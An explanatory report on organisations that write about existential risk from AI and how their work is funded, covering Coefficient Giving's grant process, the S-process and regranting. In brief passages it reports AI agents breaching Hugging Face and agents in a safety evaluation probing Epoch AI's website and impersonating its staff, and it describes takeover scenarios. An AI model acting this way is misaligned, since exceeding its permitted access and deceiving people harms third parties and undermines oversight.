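# Newsletters, media outlets and think tanks that analyse existential risk from AI: what they do and who funds them

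## What these organisations are and what they produce

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI systems could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People might survive but permanently lose control of their future, either to AI systems with their own aims or to a small group that uses AI to seize power. Informed people disagree enormously about how likely these outcomes are.

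Several kinds of organisation study existential risk from AI and explain it to others: newsletters, news and commentary sites, programmes that train journalists, forecasting groups, think tanks and watchdogs. They produce articles, data and scenarios, and some train writers. Their main work is not engineering safer AI systems, passing a particular law or electing a particular candidate. Most are small nonprofits, and most depend on a few philanthropic donors, especially Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk.

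In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff place these organisations in a wider sector of everyone trying to reduce extreme risks from AI "through and with private philanthropy". They distinguish this sector from AI ethics, which is mainly concerned with bias, transparency, power and inequality. Both camps worry about privacy, misinformation and lost jobs, and Campos and Schiff concede that short descriptions of either camp misdescribe many of its members. The extreme-risk sector differs in the weight its members give to catastrophe and extinction, a concern that some critics regard as speculative.

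### The boundary with technical work and campaigning

Redwood Research is a technical nonprofit whose researchers study how to keep AI systems under control. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood investigated the breach by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood as well as many newsletters and think tanks, so technical groups can't be distinguished from those that mainly publish analysis by who funds them. They have to be distinguished by their work, and even that distinction is imprecise, since some of the data groups described below also run experiments.

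Campaigning is easier to recognise. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports an analysis which found that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races by mid-October 2026. One of the groups, Guardrails Alliance, is backed by tech workers and opposes some candidates by name. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations, says its work includes coordinating state, federal and international policy efforts and running campaigns on messages "proven to move people from concern to action". Some of its members do research, but the coalition itself exists to campaign.

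American law classifies groups by what they may do with their money. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code can offer its donors a tax deduction. In exchange, it must stay out of election campaigns, and lobbying (trying to influence specific legislation) may not be a "substantial part" of what it does. Congress didn't define "substantial", but since 1976 most public charities have been able to choose a numerical limit under section 501(h) instead: 20% of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its purposes in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the rest. The limit can't exceed $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year on its purposes could spend $250,000 of it on lobbying, with no more than a quarter of that going to appeals to the general public.

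The ceiling on lobbying restricts newsletters and think tanks less than it might seem to, because the tax regulations do not count "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" as lobbying. A charity's staff may conclude in print that a bill is good or bad, provided they set out the facts fully enough for readers to reach their own view and do not urge readers to contact a legislator. Advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing is also exempt.

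Donations to a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, are not tax-deductible, but the organisation may lobby without limit for its purposes. It may also support candidates, as long as this is not its primary activity, and it usually does not have to name its donors publicly. A political committee exists to influence elections and must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Lobbying falls outside its tax-exempt purpose. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates.

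Many groups get round the limits of any one legal form by running two organisations. A charity and a 501(c)(4) can share a name, leaders and offices as long as they keep separate accounts and the charity does not subsidise activities it may not carry out itself. Guardrails Alliance pairs a 501(c)(4) with a super PAC, and Curi reported that it had raised $11.7 million, a figure that covers both. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that publishes a newsletter and pays for a commentary site, has a sister 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In 2024 the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed it. The charity's description of its mission, reprinted by Play Podcasts, lists safety research, building the field and "advocating for safety standards". Its publications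 count as work that studies and explains the risk, but a good part of what the charity does falls outside that category.

A publication can stay within these limits, with no charity's money going to a candidate, and still affect politics. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, after a backlash from OpenAI staff. They added that their own publication's coverage had reportedly helped to fuel the backlash.

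### Newsletters and news sites

That publication is Transformer, the closest thing the field has to a trade newspaper. Shakeel Hashim, who had been a news editor at *The Economist* and head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, started it as a weekly email. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, was an early source of donors and staff for work on AI risk. In his launch post, Hashim called Transformer "unashamedly opinionated", like *The Economist*. When the podcast AXRP interviewed him for *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* (2025), he was still writing it while working as grants director at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the nonprofit that publishes it.

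In September 2025 Hashim announced "Transformer 2.0", with a managing editor from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a reporter who had worked at *Vox* and *Wired*, and an opinion editor with experience at *The New York Times*. By April 2026, according to Transformer's *We're hiring a Head of Audience*, it had a four-person newsroom and was recruiting its first non-editorial employee. Its intended readers are "decision makers", and it has grown fastest among those in Washington.

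*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the issue of 4 December 2026, leads with a comparison of three bills before Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones, and none would override stricter state laws. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, since it would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act prescribes least. The comparison saves a congressional aide the afternoon it would take to get this information from the bills themselves.

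Transformer's editors believe there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing AI that will radically reshape it, and that such technology could pose society-wide risks. They say on the site's About page that they do not know how likely this is, and that they cover AI "through that lens". Readers therefore know in advance what the editors consider newsworthy, though they cannot judge from the stated premise alone whether it distorts the reporting.

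The Center for AI Safety aims its *AI Safety Newsletter* at a wider audience and tells readers they need no technical background. Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks write it, sometimes with Alice Blair, and published it about once a fortnight in the second half of 2026. Each issue briefly explains two or three events. Issue 86, dated 24 November, led with accusations of recklessness against Anthropic as the company went public. The previous issue covered the midterm elections and a dispute over strategy among safety advocates.

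Zvi Mowshowitz's one-man newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is at the opposite extreme of length. In weekly AI instalments, which began in early 2023, he collects and critiques news, papers, model releases and other people's arguments. Posting on the discussion forum LessWrong as Zvi (2026), he wrote in *AI #197* on 3 December that he had gone back to a full seven-day schedule and was still behind. That issue has an estimated reading time of 78 minutes on the forum. His readers already follow the subject closely, and many of them work in it. He also helps to decide where money goes. A week earlier, in *AI #196*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave thanks that people trusted him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. Most newspapers would forbid a commentator from also being a minor patron of the field he covers, but this is fairly common among people who write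 about AI risk.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written the newsletter Import AI since 2016, before the company existed. He summarises new research papers for technically minded readers and adds his own view of where they lead. In issue 476, which Hashim and Irwin quoted in October 2026, he brought forward his forecast for full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can build better AI systems by themselves, saying he now thought 2027 more likely than 2028. Clark is worth reading because he sees evidence that outsiders cannot, but he also helps to run a company whose value depends on the same forecast.

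### Commentary sites and journalism programmes

Unlike newsletters, which have regular authors, commentary sites have editorial teams that commission outside specialists. The Center for AI Safety launched one such site, AI Frontiers, in April 2025 and announced it in its *AI Safety Newsletter 51* as a forum for expert views. In their welcome post, the editors argued that experts who want to take part in public debate must either contend with social media or spend years building a following. The site offers them a quicker way to reach researchers and policymakers, and it publishes new articles every week. Its about page lists a team of seven, including two senior editors, Simon Goldstein and Wesley Holliday, who are academic philosophers.

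Hendrycks is editor-in-chief, and he also founded and directs the Center for AI Safety, which funds the site, according to AI Frontiers' *Dan Hendrycks*. In September 2026 he published an essay there against utilitarian thinking at AI companies. The site still publishes a range of other contributors. Recent articles have argued for giving government the power to halt AI development rather than nationalising it, against early bans on legal personhood for AI, and for federal funding of start-ups that defend against AI misuse. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published on 19 November 2026, attacked the movement that supplied much of the field's early money and staff. That is some evidence of openness, although Hendrycks's own essay criticises related ideas and the editors may have liked Williams's argument.

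*Asterisk*, a magazine founded in 2022, commissions longer pieces for educated general readers. Its editors organise issues around themes and cover AI alongside subjects such as biosecurity, forecasting and how science works. The magazine can therefore introduce AI risk to people who would never open a newsletter about it.

The Tarbell Center publishes Transformer and places reporters in other organisations' newsrooms. It had 12 staff in October 2026, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page describes its main programme, which lasts a year and begins in June with a full-time remote course on AI and journalism, including guest lectures and graded assignments. Fellows then meet in person for a week and work as reporters at a host outlet from September to May, with a possible further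 year. Past hosts include *CBS News*, *TIME*, *MIT Technology Review* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows, who need at least seven years' professional experience, earn up to $135,000. Applications for the 2027–28 intake closed on 22 November 2026.

Tarbell, a 501(c)(3) charity, also supports work by people it has not trained. Its listing on a donation platform, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, describes awards of $1,000 to $15,000 for individual pieces of reporting. It has recently begun offering larger sums to whole newsrooms through a fund that Tani (2026) revealed in October 2026 in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. According to Editor and Publisher's digest of the story, published under the same title, the fund's first recipient was *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR.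 Separately, Tarbell is helping an NPR desk expand its coverage of how AI affects politics, money and power.

Testimony on Manifund about whether this training improves journalism is mixed and comes from inside the field. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote in September 2025, while recommending a $10,000 donation, that Tarbell's fellows had read his papers before they called, asked critical questions and made fewer errors than the average journalist he dealt with. Mowshowitz, reviewing Tarbell two months later, was favourable but doubted whether people trying to do this work needed fellowships, since technology reporting was growing daily and he never ran short of material. Neither man compared fellows with similar reporters who had not done the programme, which would be necessary to settle the question.

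Trained writers tend to stay in the field. According to his biography at *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, Jakub Kraus wrote a weekly newsletter at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. He then held a Tarbell fellowship at *Lawfare* before returning to advocacy as an associate editor at the Center for AI Safety. Such moves between advocacy and journalism are hard to avoid in a field this small, and they spread assumptions as well as skills.

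### Data, forecasts, think tanks and watchdogs

Epoch AI supplies many of the numbers that journalists and officials use when they write about AI. It keeps public databases of AI models, data centres, chip sales and company finances, and runs benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed Epoch's output from a few weeks that autumn. It included an estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power had gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, and a finding that biologists acknowledged using general chatbots almost as often as specialised AI tools. Epoch had also tested whether GLM 5.3, an openly downloadable model, could attack the Firefox browser. The model built working exploits for six versions at about $1,000 each.

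Epoch belongs with the explainers even though the Firefox test is technical research, because its staff test models to measure and publish what AI can do, while Redwood's researchers want to make AI systems controllable. Epoch has also become a subject of the news it covers. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three episodes in October 2026 in which AI agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch's site for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data.

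The AI Futures Project presents its forecasts as stories. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led its best-known work, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It describes, period by period, what the team expected AI companies and governments to do as AI systems took over more of AI research, with separate estimates of computing power and the speed of progress to support the narrative. The story has two endings. In one, the leading company slows down and keeps control of its systems; in the other, it races on and the AI eventually kills humanity. Writing a scenario requires committing to details that an abstract argument can skip, so critics can identify exactly which step they reject. But vivid detail makes a story more persuasive while making it less probable, since every added event must also happen. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th percentile range for the arrival of artificial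 superintelligence was 2027 to 2195, far wider than the title suggests.

Think tanks work on questions that take longer to research. Forethought, whose researchers include Tom Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, published more than 20 papers in its first year. One argued that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. Another described how a small group might use AI to seize power, through military or government systems that obey the group and no longer need many people to cooperate. Forethought's staff think researchers have neglected such dangers in favour of misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

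Forethought's donation page also includes unusually specific claims about its influence. Its staff say that they advise people at frontier AI companies, that their work shaped the list of priority problems at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and that it led to a venture capital fund for AI safety. The claim about 80,000 Hours is the easiest to check because the charity cites the papers on its site. Outsiders can't check advice given privately to companies.

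Other think tanks focus more on current policy. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Oxford University and left it in 2021. Its researchers write about the regulation of advanced models and the international politics of AI, and its fellowships have trained many of the people who now work on these subjects elsewhere. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which began in 2023, writes for officials in Washington, particularly about export controls on chips and the security of AI companies. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on several extreme risks, including AI and biological threats, and has pressed the government to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. In their publications, all three turn technical findings into proposals that officials can act on, such as a rule, a reporting duty or a new office.

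Watchdogs track whether companies keep their promises. The Midas Project, which Tyler Johnston started in 2024, records changes to AI companies' published safety policies, including changes the companies don't announce. In June 2025, it and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, an archive of documents and reporting on OpenAI's leadership and its plan to change its corporate structure. Watchdogs are the closest of these organisations to campaigners, because their records of broken promises help make the case for enforcement. The Midas Project has also run public campaigns to get particular companies to adopt safety policies.

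### Origins and shared beliefs

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest of these organisations, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 to speed up the creation of human-level AI. According to Campos and Schiff, it turned to countering the danger in 2005, after its staff concluded that such a system might wipe out humanity. Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford the same year. Neither institute was a publication or a think tank in the usual sense. The two groups exchanged ideas on mailing lists and later on LessWrong, and effective altruism, which took its name in 2011, brought donors and recruits. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012. The Future of Life Institute followed in 2014, the year Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* first brought the argument that AI might wipe out humanity to a wide readership. The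 audience remained small and specialised for most of the following decade. It grew suddenly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of the newsletters, commentary sites and journalism programmes date from that year or later. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and Forethought's staff name it among the bodies whose work they hope to continue.

A February 2026 survey gives some measure of the beliefs these organisations might be expected to share, given their common origins. The organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential security asked attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field, for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and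 none was below 5%. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Asked which kinds of work most needed more resources, respondents put advocacy, policy and corporate campaigning near the top, and only 15% chose technical safety research.

These leaders agree that the danger is serious but disagree widely about its size, with the highest estimate at 95%. They agree partly because of how they were selected. One researcher objected that the organisers had invited people in part because they already shared a certain outlook, and had then given them a reading list that promoted some of the priorities the survey later found. The organisers accepted the point about invitations, which they considered natural for an event on existential risk, but thought the reading list had mattered less. An earlier forecasting tournament,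 which included experts on the subject and people with strong records in prediction, produced a far wider range of estimates. Excluding a handful of people who answered zero, estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from less than one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. That question was narrower because it left out disempowerment, but this can hardly explain why the lowest estimates were so much lower. People who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of writing about it, so the survey can't easily show whether donors shaped the field's beliefs or paid people who already held them.

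## How the money is awarded

How donors find recipients partly determines whether they shape the field's beliefs or fund people who already hold them. Coefficient Giving's staff mostly seek out recipients themselves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Skype's founding engineer Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money, takes applications and uses temporary advisers and software to divide the money among applicants. Other donors let a trusted individual or an advisory firm choose.

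### From first conversation to renewal at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how grants are usually made. An employee called the grant investigator identifies a promising person or organisation, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If those colleagues think the idea is worth pursuing, the investigator spends one to three months finding out what the work might achieve, what could go wrong and how the applicant would use grants of different sizes. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. A typical applicant spends about 20 hours on the process. The investigator then makes the full case to a manager and senior leaders, who often decide within two weeks. Some senior staff also control small pools of money that they can spend without the standard approval, and occasional open calls let people the funder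 doesn't know apply.

Conditional approval is not a legal promise, but more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through. Coefficient Giving generally passes its recommendation to a separate body that holds the funds, such as the Good Ventures Foundation (set up by Moskovitz and Tuna) or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That body carries out legal checks and makes the formal decision. In 2024, the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and 76 days for universities outside the United States.

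Coefficient Giving's approval process became quicker in 2026. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, reported that the technical safety team had changed its approval process for one call for proposals and that other teams were considering something similar. Later in the year, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), also from Coefficient Giving, reported that a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman first spoke to the funder 12 days before it approved $10 million for him to start an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Staff say they are hurrying because powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and because they want organisations to have grown by the time an expected wave of new donors appears.

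Because fewer people approve each grant, the investigator's judgement counts for more, and investigators often know the applicants. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. Investigators must list relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which may be telling the approvers about the tie, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the case. These rules can catch an investigator who favours a friend, but can do little about one who finds a project promising because its founder shares their view of AI risk.

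Coefficient Giving does not require written reports from grant recipients by default. Instead, its investigators call recipients or send them a form, commonly every six months. Individuals, companies, foreign groups without American tax-exempt status and projects that involve lobbying often have to report formally. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation also asks some recipients for annual reports. Coefficient Giving's staff typically never see these reports and advise recipients to spend as little time on them as possible.

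A recipient of general support may spend the money on anything within its mission. A restricted grant pays for a particular project, and the recipient must return any money it has not spent or committed by the end date, unless it gets an extension. Recipients of either kind of grant may choose whether to name Coefficient Giving as a funder in their research. Coefficient Giving lists grants on its website by default, so readers can often find the connection there even if the recipient doesn't disclose it.

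A funder has leverage over a recipient mainly at renewal. As a grant nears its end, an investigator reviews what the recipient has achieved and decides whether to make the case for funding it again. In at least one of its programmes, Coefficient Giving often responds to an unsuccessful renewal with an exit grant, a further year of money at the same annual rate, but recipients are not entitled to one.

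Epoch AI, the data group, has just obtained a renewal of $68 million over three years from Coefficient Giving, more than double what it received from the funder over the previous four. The grant has risen from less than $8.5 million a year to nearly $23 million, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity with the money. Three years is a long term for this field, but an organisation that has hired to match a grant of this size would struggle to replace it, so its managers have reason to care what one investigator thinks of their work, even if that investigator never comments on a draft.

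### The S-process

For each round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits a panel of "recommenders" rather than keeping a permanent staff of investigators. The recommenders read the applications and enter their estimates of each one's value into a computer program. The fund calls this the S-process (the S stands for "simulation").

Applications for the main 2026 round closed on 22 April. Individuals and nonprofits without charity status needed a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages money on a project's behalf. Companies could apply without one if they were incorporated and had a company bank account. To be sure of consideration, every applicant also needed a "speculation grant", a quick award from one of a group of people chosen by Tallinn or an adviser to the fund. Recommenders can admit applications without a speculation grant, but more than 95% of the applications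 evaluated in past rounds had one. The people who award these small grants therefore usually decide which applicants are considered for larger ones.

Six recommenders worked on the main track, which had an expected budget of $10 million to $20 million. Three more looked for projects that use AI to strengthen freedom, and another three looked for projects that help people with little power. The fund expected to spend $2 million to $4 million through each of these smaller panels.

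Each recommender draws a curve for each organisation they evaluate, showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The curve may fall or stay flat but not rise, on the assumption that an organisation spends its first money on its best ideas. Recommenders argue about one another's curves in a series of meetings and revise their own. Tallinn also draws a curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting them direct another dollar. The program then gives out the money in small steps ($1,000 each in one earlier round), with each step going to the use with the highest stated value.

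Suppose a donor has $600,000, two recommenders called Ana and Ben, and three applicants, and the program allocates $100,000 at a time. The table shows the value each recommender places on an applicant's first, second and third $100,000, whichever recommender provides it.

| Organisation | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | 9, 5, 2 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Think tank | 8, 7, 6 | 4, 2, 1 |
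| Forecasting group | 1, 0, 0 | 10, 8, 3 |

The donor values successive sums of $100,000 sent through Ana at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and through Ben at 7, 5, 3 and 1. The six highest values are 10, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, so the turns go Ana, Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben, Ana. Ana gives $100,000 to the newsletter, a grant she values at 9, and then $100,000 to the think tank (8). Ben gives $100,000 to the forecasting group (10). Ana then gives the think tank a second $100,000, which she values at 7, because she values a second $100,000 for the newsletter at 5. Ben gives the forecasting group another $100,000 (8), and Ana uses the last turn to give the think tank a third $100,000 (6). The think tank ends up with $300,000, the forecasting group with $200,000 and the newsletter with $100,000.

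Ana thinks the forecasting group is close to worthless, but it still gets a third of the money. A committee that funded only what both members liked would have rejected it. The result depends heavily on the donor. If he had valued Ben's second $100,000 at 1 instead of 5, Ana would have had five turns out of six, and the forecasters and the newsletter would have swapped places.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes some further parts of the real process. A simulated recommender averages everybody's curves, weighting each person equally, and directs a share of the money. This helps applicants whom many people like moderately. The Tarbell Center, for example, got $402,000 of its $783,000 that way, more than from any of the three panels. Tallinn could also make final adjustments, and the Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*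 states that funders always have the last word.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 result resembles that of Ben's forecasters. The institute received $1,561,000 from the three recommenders on the freedom panel and only $46,000 from the six on the main panel. This may be partly because two of the main panel's members, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the institute. In an earlier round, recommenders had to declare such conflicts and could not fund the organisation concerned, though their colleagues could.

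Applicants could also improve their chances by accepting some of their money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other donors contribute. The Centre for the Governance of AI accepted $696,000 of its $756,000 this way. The pledges are a sensible attempt to stop organisations relying on a single donor, but a recipient that can't find other donors doesn't receive the pledged money.

Because the curves extend beyond the budget, the fund can also calculate how its recommenders would have distributed more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows that another $5 million would have brought the Tarbell Center $150,000 and the AI Futures Project only $20,000. The AI Futures Project had already received about $2 million, and the recommenders evidently thought additional money would be more useful elsewhere.

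The process works only if the curves reflect what recommenders think. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the 2026 recommenders doubted that they do. According to the post, an experienced colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed them when challenged. Another recommender, who suspected that the example was about them, thought the figure made more sense in context but endorsed the criticism as a whole. The first recommender also complained of buggy software, poorly prepared recommenders and a five-month wait between the deadline and a decision. Because the fund settles each recommender's budget only at the very end, nobody can tell applicants roughly what to expect before then.

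The head of the company that runs the process replied that it had corrected the worst bug within a day, and that speculation grants exist to get money out sooner. Speculators had approved more than $8 million of these grants in April and May. He also disputed some details of the workload, saying that recommenders had to skim all 200 or so proposals but form opinions on only 50. That is still a lot of reading for people with other jobs, and an organisation that recommenders already know has an advantage.

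The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says it sets no reporting requirements and generally does not track what recipients do, although the body that pays the grant may ask for reports. By default, recipients must release any resulting intellectual property openly. They must also apply again for each round, usually to a different set of recommenders, so a large grant in one round offers little assurance of another in the next. An organisation can lose most of its grant when a recommender who strongly supported it is no longer on the panel, even if its work has not changed.

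### Regranting and advised giving

Donors who have no time to judge applications can use regranting, in which they give money to an intermediary who chooses the final recipients. Manifund, an online platform founded in 2023, gives budgets to individual regrantors, who can each approve a project without persuading a committee. The money can arrive within days, and the platform publishes the regrantor's reasons, as it did when Marius Hobbhahn recommended $10,000 for the Tarbell Center. Most of these grants are one-off, so a recipient who needs more has to convince the same regrantor again or find another. Regrantors, in turn, depend on donors to refill their budgets.

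The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations, and its managers choose which applications to fund. The applications come mainly from people starting something new. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it approved 263 of 878 applications, with an average grant of $34,600. That would support one writer for about five and a half months at the lowest salary the Tarbell Center now pays its fellows. A grant of this size can get a newsletter started, but the author must begin looking for more funding almost immediately.

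These funders overlap. In 2026 Oliver Habryka, one of the S-process's developers, launched Lightcone Commons, which uses a similar method for many donors at once and aims to run a round every three months. The LTFF planned to put about $2 million into the first round, alongside Tallinn and Moskovitz. An applicant who approaches several funders may therefore find some of the same people's money behind each of them.

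Advisers such as Longview Philanthropy work for the donor. Longview runs a public fund, which took $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025 and made six grants, but it mainly serves donors who give more than $100,000. These donors can use private funds, including one for AI, or ask for their own giving strategy. Longview sends reports on the private funds only to the donors, which allows it to back confidential or unusually risky projects. This is a reasonable service, but outsiders depend on recipients to disclose the grants. Coefficient Giving does similar work for donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Its *Custom grant portfolios* offers them vetted recommendations monthly, quarterly or annually, and the donors either pay recipients themselves or have Coefficient Giving handle contracts and reporting. What a recipient must promise and how long it can rely on the money therefore vary with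 the donor, who can change interests and end the arrangement without explaining why.

### A gift large enough to live on

The Future of Life Institute hardly has to worry about winning grants because of a gift it received in 2021. Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it a holding of Shiba Inu coins, a joke currency that had suddenly become valuable, and attached no conditions. The institute put the gift at about $665 million and treats it as something like an endowment.

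A paper value like this is unreliable because selling so many coins would have lowered their price. But even half the sum would support spending of about $13 million a year at a rate of 4%, as long as investment returns kept pace. The institute can plan a decade ahead, make its own grants and take positions that would alarm a cautious funder. Its own board has to assess what the money achieves, because no outside investigator returns every year or two to ask about the last grant the institute received.

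### Income from outside the field

Money from people who are not trying to reduce AI risk comes with other obligations.

| Source | What the recipient owes | How long it lasts | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Regular work that readers will pay for | A month or a year at a time | Income usually falls gradually, as readers cancel |
| Sponsorship | Advertising space or a public credit | One issue, event or season | The publisher finds another sponsor or cuts costs |
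| University post | Research or teaching under the university's rules | The length of the contract | Staff lose their posts and their institutional home |
| Government grant or contract | Agreed work, accounts and sometimes an audit | Often one to five years | The project ends, sometimes at short notice after an election |
| Paid research | A finished product, sometimes in confidence | Until delivery | Staff need another client |

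Subscriptions spread the risk over the most people, but they require a large readership. On Substack, which hosts many of these newsletters, a writer who charges $100 a year keeps about $86 after the platform's 10% share and card fees. Earning $100,000 before tax would take nearly 1,200 paying readers. If one reader in twenty pays, the newsletter needs more than 23,000 subscribers in total, which is a lot for detailed coverage of AI policy. A newsletter for a few hundred congressional aides may be more useful than its circulation suggests and still bring in too little to pay one reporter. Mowshowitz makes his posts free and invites readers to pay anyway, which works for a prolific writer with a devoted following but would be harder for a newsroom.

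Universities give research groups prestige and administrative help in return for a share of their grants. Coefficient Giving caps that share at 10% of a project's direct costs. The greater danger for a research group is losing control of its own affairs. The Future of Humanity Institute had willing donors, but the Oxford faculty that housed it froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in 2024.

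Commissioned work can come with stricter terms than a grant. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, under an agreement that at first prevented Epoch from naming its client. Government contracts are more open but involve much more administration. An American nonprofit that spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year must normally commission a special audit, which would be a noticeable burden for a group of five.

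### When a donor fails or says no

The field's most sudden loss of funding came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed. Its Future Fund, launched that February, had promised large sums for work on AI and other long-term risks. The fund's staff resigned and warned recipients that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Some organisations had already hired people based on those promises.

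Recipients could still lose money they had already been paid, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover payments made before the failure. In 2023 FTX's administrators sought documents from the Center for AI Safety about the $6.5 million it had received the year before. Within weeks of the collapse, Coefficient Giving had invited applications from recipients left short of funding. This saved some projects and made the field more dependent on Coefficient Giving, its largest remaining donor.

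More often, a funder declines to give. In May 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy in Washington, announced that its usual funders had turned it down and that it would have to close unless it raised more money within 30 days. The center published a newsletter and research, but its main work was advocacy, which meant drafting model legislation and trying to persuade congressional offices to support strict rules. Funders may have doubted its strategy or results, or preferred other groups, so its case is weak evidence of how they treat organisations that only publish analysis. It better illustrates the value of reserves, because an organisation that learns of a refusal with a month's money left has no time to build up subscriptions, win a government contract or wait for the next S-process round.

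## Who pays, according to grant records

Coefficient Giving is the main recorded source of money for the organisations that explain existential risk from AI, with Jaan Tallinn a distant second. Grant records are good enough to establish this, but they are less reliable on exact sums because each kind of list omits different grants.

### What the records leave out

In autumn 2026, Coefficient Giving's public grant list showed 88 grants for that year, worth about $287 million, from the two funds that cover AI and other catastrophic risks. But Coefficient Giving had committed $352 million to AI safety work in August alone. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) identified three of the missing grants: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend); more than $70 million for Redwood Research; and the $10 million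 for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. Coefficient Giving had announced all three, but they weren't on the list yet.

Existing entries in the list also change. Over two weeks in September 2026, the 2025 total for one of the two funds fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified some grants. Researchers can therefore report different totals without error if they downloaded the list at different times.

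Announcements can overstate what recipients get. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round totalled $64.6 million when the fund published its recommendations on 30 September, but had fallen to $63.1 million two weeks later. In between, the fund withdrew one researcher's grant because it objected to his public statements.

Tax returns are better evidence that money changed hands. American charities and foundations file a yearly return, Form 990 or a variant of it, that lists the larger grants they made. But a foundation whose accounts follow the calendar year can, with an extension, file its 2025 return as late as mid-November 2026, so a grant made in January 2025 may not become public for nearly two years. The field's largest funder more than doubled its giving in 2025 and expects to nearly triple it in 2026, so a two-year-old record describes a much smaller field. American returns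 also omit most of what foreign funders give directly, and two of the larger ones, Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, are based in Switzerland and Britain.

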